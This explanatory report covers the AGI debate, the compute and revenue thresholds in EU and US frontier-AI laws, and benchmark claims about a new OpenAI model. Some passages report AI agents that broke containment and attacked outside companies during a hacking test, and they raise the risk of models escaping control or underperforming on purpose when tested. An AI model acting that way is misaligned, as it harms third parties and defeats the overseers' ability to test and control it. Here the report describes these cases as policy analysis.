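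Other critics question the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its social effects are hard to predict, citing AI companions and "AI psychosis", which surprised most observers. They write that in an ideal world, "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, instead complain that writers on AGI treat it as a magic solvent for human institutions.

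### What both sides agreed

In November 2025 the two camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini organised and drafted. They define "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both camps broadly agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.

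They reason that when a machine takes over one task, workers usually move to another that machines still do badly. Strong AGI would by definition be at least as good as the best humans at learning the new task, so workers would have nowhere obvious to move. Whether a system meets this definition, at least, therefore matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor reconcile this with their earlier essay by arguing that no laboratory could build strong AGI on its own. They think it would have to learn from real use over a long period, so it would arrive gradually. They accept that if strong AGI is in use within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

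The camps agreed that AI might reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team only narrowly held this view, with median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Seven months earlier, their dates had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

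They also agreed on more policy than their dispute suggests. Because nobody knows how to make AI reliably act as people intend, Kapoor and colleagues want developers to treat every system as possibly misaligned and not let current AI control critical systems. They call for independent audits and want governments to watch for any company whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret.

### Adoption, revenue and output in 2026

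*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau survey question. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. The share of factory power from electric motors rose less than half as fast between 1909 and 1919. But this comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it is, because the factory figure measures how much of the work electricity did, while a firm can count as an AI user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot.

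McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect from AI on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but it is weak evidence for their view. Companies that are still paying to reorganise may not have seen gains yet, and competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

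The laboratories' revenue is the best evidence for fast adoption. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion the next month. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source quoted by Reuters. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts argues that this trend should outweigh anecdotes about firms that find AI hard to integrate.

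Revenue reflects how heavily people use AI better than user counts do, because heavy users tend to pay more. But it doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. Even if every dollar came from American customers, the highest of these figures would be less than half a percent of a $30 trillion US economy.

In programming, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If, for example, writing code were 36% of the work behind a release, AI made it 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, the same people would produce 30% more releases. Even instant coding would raise the total by only 56%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people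 to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about delays of this kind, although AI may eventually speed up that work too.

### Updates on automated research and control

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan still expects AI's effects to take decades, and he compares the change in mental work to what machines once did to physical work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues describe two case studies in which they gave agents unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. In August, the newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor run published an essay on the case studies titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

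Two cases are weak evidence, and the laboratories report faster progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had predicted AI "research interns" by September 2026, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that by its own measurements it had reached this goal. People still set priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

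According to Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team also checked its own scenario and found that events were moving about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months. But AI had sped up AI research by only 17% as much as the team had forecast for that point. This shortfall is more damaging to the scenario than the slower pace, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

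An incident in July 2026 is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, which is roughly the response Narayanan and Kapoor predict when a system misbehaves, but the agents had already attacked another company.

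### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions without waiting decades. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI out-argued debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. These results make it harder to believe that trained humans are close to the limit of persuasion. They do not quite refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment.

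A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. It would also count against his view if profits and releases rose as fast as AI use, because that would suggest that firms no longer need years to adapt.

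*AI 2027* would have to be reconsidered if AI did most of the work of AI research and progress hardly accelerated. Agents that still could not book a flight reliably in the mid-2030s would also be evidence against it, since it predicts that developers will fix such failures within about ten years. Slower revenue growth would be weaker evidence, because prices can fall while use grows.

If a laboratory fully automated its own research, the results would test both views. Transformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, put the chance of this happening by the end of 2026 at 10%. If models then improved much faster while hospitals, ministries and factories changed at their usual pace, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy even under the conditions least favourable to them. Their central claim would be wrong if the new models led to reliable products and widely changed how firms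 work within a year or two.

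## How laws define advanced AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments would have no reason to change their plans on the day a company declared it had built AGI. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have in effect agreed, because no duty in their main laws on advanced AI depends on the term AGI. The duties start at a certain amount of training compute, and some also depend on the developer's revenue. Most official texts that name AGI or superintelligence order studies, record voluntary promises or propose laws that have not passed.

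### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. This is a much lower bar than AGI, despite the similar name, because the definition does not compare the model with people. The chatbots of 2023, which DeepMind's researchers rated as only Emerging AGI, would qualify.

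"A wide range" is as vague here as in DeepMind's levels, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added a compute threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's draft had suggested 10²², a tenth of that, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes. The threshold is only a guide, because a very large model that only transcribed speech could exceed it without being general, and a smaller model could fall below it and still be general.

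A common rule of thumb shows what such numbers mean:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the values that a model learns), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each parameter is used in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more. A model with a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, therefore reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. As of 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

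The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". According to the Commission's guidelines (copy hosted by PPC Land, 2025), its developer must then also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can designate a smaller model too, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The compute threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever the best models improve, even if the danger from an older model stays the same.

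### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It regulates "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. "Foundation model" is a loose term. New York defines it similarly, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists three criteria: the model is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a range of tasks.

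The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so the law can cover a company before its model exists. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the framework must describe how the company sets and assesses its risk thresholds. Catastrophic risks include a model escaping its developer's control, carrying out certain cyberattacks or serious crimes, and giving expert-level help with biological, chemical,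 radiological or nuclear weapons.

The legislature's version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. By then legislators had replaced the cost test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The final act also omits the outside audits in earlier drafts but still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState.

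Illinois brought back the audits with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it was the first of the three laws to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its definitions and thresholds are otherwise similar to those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect, and the fines match New York's (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

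| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
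| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which means practically every major developer in the world.

### One model under four laws

A hypothetical company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a chatbot with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 250 billion × 20 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁵, operations by the rule of thumb. The company has never trained anything larger. It offers the chatbot in Europe and in all three states, and all four laws are in effect.

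In Europe, the chatbot exceeds the first threshold by a factor of 300 and the second by a factor of three. The company must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, the company must also test it, manage the risks and report serious incidents. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has high-impact capabilities or foreseeably will, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. The company could calculate the training compute before buying any chips, so the notice could be due well before training ends. It may argue that its model is an exception. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue.

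The company is not a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, because its model used less than a third of the compute needed to qualify. The state laws do not require it to file a report or publish a framework, and it would not need an audit. The next table shows cases where one or both of the numbers are different.

| Training compute | Revenue | European Union | The three states |
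|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | General-purpose model, presumed systemic risk | No frontier duties |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | $600 million | Same | No frontier duties |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Same | Transparency and incident reports |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | Same | The same reports, a published safety framework and, in Illinois, an annual audit |

A second company that builds on the chatbot could also have duties under European law. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a chatbot trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵, and ordinary fine-tuning would fall far short of it.

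Classifying the chatbot in this example did not require comparing it with a human being. Under the three state laws, a system trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not count as a frontier model even if it met Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, while a mediocre chatbot trained with twice as much compute would.

### AGI in the US defence act

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, mentions AGI four times. It gave the Pentagon until April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study which technologies could lead to AGI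 and whether America's adversaries are pursuing it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) does not define AGI. It defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to an older statute, and "innovation ecosystem" as a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies. An earlier Senate bill, listed in Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, would have named the panel the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress dropped the term from the title, but the committee's instructions still use it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, in a commentary for the research institute LawAI, count the committee among the act's most notable AI provisions.

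Leaving the term undefined does little harm when officials are ordered to study something, because they can compare several definitions in their report. It is a bigger problem when they assess adversaries. An analyst who agrees with Chen and colleagues that language models are already AGI would conclude that China has it, while one who uses the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could conclude from the same Chinese models that AGI is decades away.

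### Two bills on superintelligence

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, does contain a definition. "Artificial superintelligence" is AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them:

- It can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
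- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve itself without help, so that it "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

Most researchers would call the second of these AGI, because matching humans in most domains falls far short of being smarter than all humans combined. It covers only mental work, and "most" is as unclear here as in OpenAI's charter. The third combines "potentially", "capacity" and "plausibly", so it would be very hard for a prosecutor to prove that a system meets it, or for a company to prove otherwise.

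Little in the bill depends on this definition. Its duties would apply to developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue. They would have to enter a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release the system until they complied, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The testers would look for superintelligence. If it seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including possible nationalisation.

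By contrast, the Act summarized by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any AI that meets its definition. Nobody could develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". If Chen and colleagues are right, the first half of this definition already describes products with hundreds of millions of users. Their makers would reply that the systems fall below the human median in several faculties, and a judge would have to choose between the two views, as Musk once asked a judge to do with GPT-4. The second half seems closer to what the sponsors fear. Although it would be difficult to test safely, it identifies a danger rather than a level of skill.

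### "Super Intelligence" in the White House's sense

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). A week earlier, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) had described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with a term that already had a technical meaning. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term takes its definition from an existing statute on artificial intelligence. That statute, reprinted in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people set, so the new term includes programs that recommend films. Black Engineer's *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* reports that the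 US Navy has applied the new name to everything it used to call AI.

This does not alter any statute or impose duties on companies. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to assess whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. Only Congress could adopt it. A broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under every law that relies on the current one. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would make the term mandatory, though a binding rule would probably require a formal procedure and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

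Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the one-page text at length, but neither its quotations nor Arnold & Porter's summary defines superintelligence. The promises apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but the accord also appears to leave "frontier" undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common test method or auditor. Companies can presumably decide for themselves which of their models the promises cover.

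The United States and China use different names for their AI talks. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Neither government appears to have published a definition for the talks. If the Americans use "super intelligence" as the executive order does, the two names cover the same subject. If the Americans mean machines that surpass humans, the Chinese name is much broader, and the delegates could disagree about whether deepfakes or self-driving cars belong on the agenda.

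### Embodied AI in Chinese policy

Chinese government documents give more prominence to embodied AI, meaning AI with a body. In his *Report on the Work of the Government* (2025), Premier Li Qiang named it as one of the industries of the future the state would support, alongside quantum technology, biomanufacturing and 6G. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan listed it again among new sources of economic growth. The industry ministry published guidance on humanoid robots in 2023, aiming to produce them in volume by 2025 and have a secure supply chain by 2027. Section 1535 of the American defence act lists frontier models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing and new chips among the possible routes to AGI, but not robots.

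China's interest in robots is evidence of industrial priorities more than of a different idea of general intelligence. Its leaders want to build robots because the country has a large manufacturing sector and a shrinking workforce, and they could still define AGI in purely mental terms. In April 2023, the Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The first translation suggests a race to match the human mind, and the second suggests something like the EU's category of ordinary chatbots.

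### What a legal trigger needs

If a term starts a legal duty, a regulator or court must be able to check whether it applies. The term must apply before the harm that the law is meant to prevent occurs. It should also make it hard for a developer to escape the law without making its system safer.

Compute does well on the first two. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and bills for chips and electricity provide a record. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One reason is that algorithms improve. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every two to three years, as Cotra assumed in 2020, then in about three and a half to five years a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would match one that now takes 10²⁶.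 The imagined company could then sell a system as capable as today's frontier models and still have no duties under the state laws. A developer can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it run longer on each problem or giving it a better harness, neither of which adds to its training compute.

A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be unremarkable by then. A developer could also stop training just below the threshold, although California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting training into two stages.

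In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter, used to identify the few models that deserve closer examination. Other methods then determine how dangerous those models are. This answers most of the objection that a threshold catches unremarkable models, since a model flagged by mistake only has to undergo some testing. It does not address small, dangerous models, which fall below the threshold and are never examined. The European law partly addresses that problem by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. Legislators can also change the threshold. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, and the technology might change before then.

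Capability tests measure what legislators care about, such as whether a model can break into a bank's network. But nobody can test a finished model before it is built, and the July attack on Hugging Face happened during such a test. The results also depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they provide. A developer that would face expensive duties after a high score has a reason not to test thoroughly, and a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill counts an AI system "hiding its true capabilities" as scheming. Capability tests therefore work better as the second stage, run by someone other than the developer, than as the condition that decides whether the law applies.

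Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it for tax, and counting affiliates makes it harder to hide. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train the most capable model in the world without counting as a large frontier developer in any of the three states. Many companies with annual revenue far below $500 million could afford $100 million in compute, the figure in New York's original bill. Because the laws use the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company also gets up to a year in which the heavier duties don't apply. A test based on spending, like the one New York dropped, would have covered both kinds of company.

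The term "AGI" fails all three requirements unless a statute adds an operational criterion. Microsoft and OpenAI were free to choose any definition, but they eventually handed the question to a panel and then removed AGI from their payment terms. A legislature's definition would also have to bind companies that never agreed to it. A strict definition would probably be met too late, because an AI that can't form lasting memories, and so scores zero on part of Hendrycks and colleagues' test, could still help someone make a weapon. A loose definition would cover every chatbot. Under either definition, a developer could point to a single missing ability and deny that its system was general.

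Legislators could define AGI by a list of tests, as Metaculus did, but the tests would then trigger the law and the word AGI would add nothing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes better use of such a term. Compute determines who has to take part in testing, and the testers use the definition of superintelligence to decide what to watch for.

### Which policies depend on a body

AI could cause the catastrophic risks in California's law without controlling a robot. A cyberattack consists of commands sent over a network, and it can damage something physical, such as a power station, through existing equipment. Persuasion requires only text or speech. Automated AI research would take place mostly in software, with people maintaining the data centres. Making a biological weapon does require laboratory work, but a person could do that work with expert advice from an AI.

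Existing legal definitions cover AI that affects either physical or virtual environments. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an AI model as a system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", which includes effects produced through a mechanical arm or an email. If legislators had waited to regulate hacking by AI until there was an embodied AGI, such as a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been exempt.

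To plan when to retrain roofers, hospital porters and farm workers, a government needs to know what robots can do, how much they cost and how many factories can build. Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that shortages of parts and factories would hold back the spread of robots for years, however intelligent the software. If a government began retraining everybody once AI met a definition that covers only cognitive tasks, the programme would come perhaps a decade too early for roofers, and too late for paralegals if AI had already been taking over their tasks for years.

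To plan for pensions, income tax and immigration, finance ministries need separate forecasts for desk work and manual work, because governments could lose tax revenue from desk work while manual jobs still had too few workers. A single date for AGI is of little use to them, whether or not the definition includes physical work.

### Whether to keep the word

*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using AGI as a guide, and describes six traps. One is that people who use the same word believe they agree on a goal when they don't. Another is that a vague goal encourages bad science, because nobody can say what result would show that a project had failed. A third is that the term makes a choice about values look purely technical, since deciding which human abilities a machine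 should match means deciding whose abilities matter.

Their other three traps concern how a field chooses what to work on. In what the paper calls the "goal lottery", a field can adopt a goal because it attracts money or suits the available hardware, whatever its merit. Researchers build up "generality debt" when they postpone decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will do everything. The pursuit of AGI also tends to exclude people outside a small group of laboratories, including many who will have to live with the results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field set more specific and more varied goals and give more people a say in them.

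The criticism that the term "AGI" creates false agreement is well founded. The deputy secretary of defense, OpenAI's lawyers and forecasters on Metaculus all use it, and they could give arrival dates decades apart even if they agreed on what machines will be able to do and when. "Generality debt" also describes the defence act quite well, since Congress ordered a strategy and left others to work out what it should cover. The criticism of AGI as a research goal is less decisive. Physicists and doctors have pursued vague aims, such as understanding matter or curing cancer, and made them specific through individual projects. A vague goal does the most damage when money or legal rights depend on whether someone has reached it.

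Governments may have practical reasons to keep using the term AGI. Several of the richest companies in the world say they intend to build it, and a government that refused to use the term would find it harder to ask them what they mean and what they would do if they succeeded. Plans based on specific goals can also overlook general systems. A ministry could have separate plans for AI that translates, AI that writes software and AI that advises patients, but none that covered a single system that did all three and could learn whatever jobs the displaced workers moved to next. The steering committee's instruction to prepare for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones serves the same purpose as the term, and compute thresholds can't replace it, because a figure such as 10²⁶ operations doesn't indicate what to prepare for.

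A statute can name AGI in its purposes and specify a number of operations, a test or a job category in the clauses that people have to obey. Governments already do something similar with poverty, which also has no agreed definition. They pass laws against it, but the offices that pay benefits use an income limit in a stated currency and year.

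## GPT-6 Astra measured against the definitions

Researchers wrote most of these definitions with future machines in mind. In September 2026, two AI industry leaders said that AGI had arrived, both referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Two claims without a test

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he linked the claim to Astra's skill at using a computer as a person would. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once expected. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview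 with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one might cross most people's threshold, and that people have their own definitions.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was more definite, and wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post on X on 6 September congratulating OpenAI. He had discussed the test of building a $1 billion company with Lex Fridman in March, but he did not mention that or any other test in his post. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official account did not use the term AGI at the launch.

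Huang could be right despite his financial interest, but his post contains nothing that anyone could check. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Brockman had come closer to a definition earlier in the year, with a claim that can be compared with test results. He told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there", and R&D World reported that by AGI he meant AI with uneven abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

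### OpenAI's figures for computer work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the following scores. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous leading model, and the last column shows the best score OpenAI listed for another company's model.

| Test | Kind of work | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Using a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Using a computer | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
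| AutomationBench | Office automation | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's design tasks | Professional work | 50.0% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | Professional work | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |

Astra scored 41.4% in office automation, which is more than double its predecessor's score but still far from "almost any" task. The OSWorld figure also includes credit for partly finished tasks. OpenAI compares Astra with other models, not with people, so these scores don't show whether it works as well as an office employee, who might also score well below 100%.

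Other results were mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Astra scored 61 on a general index of ability, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did better than Sol on long knowledge-work tasks but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. The article also reports that Forlini compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test, which changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. Such changes are small compared with the gap between 41.4% and reliable office work, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

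### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

The most impressive result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games based on François Chollet's theory of intelligence. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Skill alone can be a misleading measure of intelligence because a developer can increase it with more training data. Two people may end up equally good at a new game, but if one needed ten minutes and the other a month, the first learned far more from each minute of play.

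Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, applies the same idea to AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to explore it, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach that goal. The games assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, so earlier study should help as little as possible.

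ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A system scores well by finishing levels without using many more actions than the human standard. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but this evidently doesn't mean that each person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

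Astra scored 62.7% on a separate, partly private set with ARC Prize's standard software, where Sol had scored 7.8%. (Forlini and a post by Chollet give 66%, but ARC Prize's table gives 62.7%.) With software that uses OpenAI's way of managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%. In that set-up it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

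ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is AGI, and when it launched the test it warned that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers "any skill", including calming an angry customer and running a school, and the games test only a small part of that range. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the test measures one specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

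ARC-AGI-3 also counts only the practice a system gets during the game. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. Chollet's definition can accommodate this objection because it takes prior knowledge into account. Using new games is a reasonable way to control for prior knowledge, but this control weakens if a developer trains a model on many similar games.

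### The model or the model with its harness

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's model. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but the harness deletes its private reasoning after each action. According to OpenAI, it also drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. The second harness keeps the reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long. The table shows Astra's results at four reasoning settings.

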